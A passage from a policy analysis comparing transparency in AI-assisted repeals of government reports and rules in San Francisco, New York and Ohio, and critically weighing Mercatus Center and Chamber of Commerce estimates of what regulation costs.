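Of the four, only San Francisco lets an outsider follow the work from the search to the vote. The city published how many reports the tool found, how many it proposed to cut and why, and the text of every change. This let people object to specific proposals, which made the process slower and more embarrassing but also saved several reports that somebody wanted. New York has published the size of its search and the number of its actions, but not the steps between them.

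Ohio has an advantage because its legislature set a deadline and made agencies report on it each year. New York could adopt the reporting without the 30% target, for example by asking each agency how many flagged provisions it has reviewed, how many it has kept, and how many repeals it has completed. An agency that kept most of its rules for good reasons could then show that it had reviewed them and wouldn't seem slow.

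### Does cutting rules lower costs?

Nobody in these four cases seems to have compared costs before and after an AI-assisted repeal. Advocates rely on broader estimates instead. Most of those the Pioneer Institute cites come from the Mercatus Center, a George Mason University research center that generally favors lighter regulation. These estimates are worth knowing, but they aren't independent evidence.

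The best-known estimate is that the growth of federal regulation has reduced US economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year since 1980, and that the economy would otherwise be about 25% larger. The 25% probably refers to an earlier date, because at 0.8% a year the gap would reach 25% after about 28 years and exceed 40% by 2026. More importantly, the estimate concerns decades of new federal rules, so it can't be used to predict what will happen if a state removes a few hundred old ones. A company that has already bought equipment and trained its staff to comply with a rule won't get that money back when the rule is removed.

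Another estimate links a 10% increase in regulation to a rise of about 2.5% in the poverty rate. Taken literally, that would move a poverty rate of 12% to 12.3%. This is an association, and states differ in many other ways that affect both poverty and regulation. California has over 420,000 restrictions and Arizona fewer than 65,000, yet California has the higher income per person. That doesn't show that restrictions raise incomes, and comparisons that point the other way need the same caution.

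The Pioneer Institute also cites a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which nearly 69% of small businesses said they spend more per employee on compliance than larger firms do. The survey mainly measures what owners believe, since most can't know what a large competitor spends, though fixed paperwork costs plausibly do weigh more on a small firm.

Estimates based on counting restrictions also give every "shall" the same weight and leave out what the rules achieve. Tracking particular requirements would be more convincing. When one state drops a requirement and a similar state keeps it, researchers can compare prices, waiting times and accidents in both states before and after the change. San Francisco could do a smaller version now. Departments could record the staff hours they no longer spend on the deleted reports, and the clerk could count how often supervisors, reporters and residents ask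 for the missing information. If the requests take longer to answer than the reports took to write, the city should bring some of the reports back.
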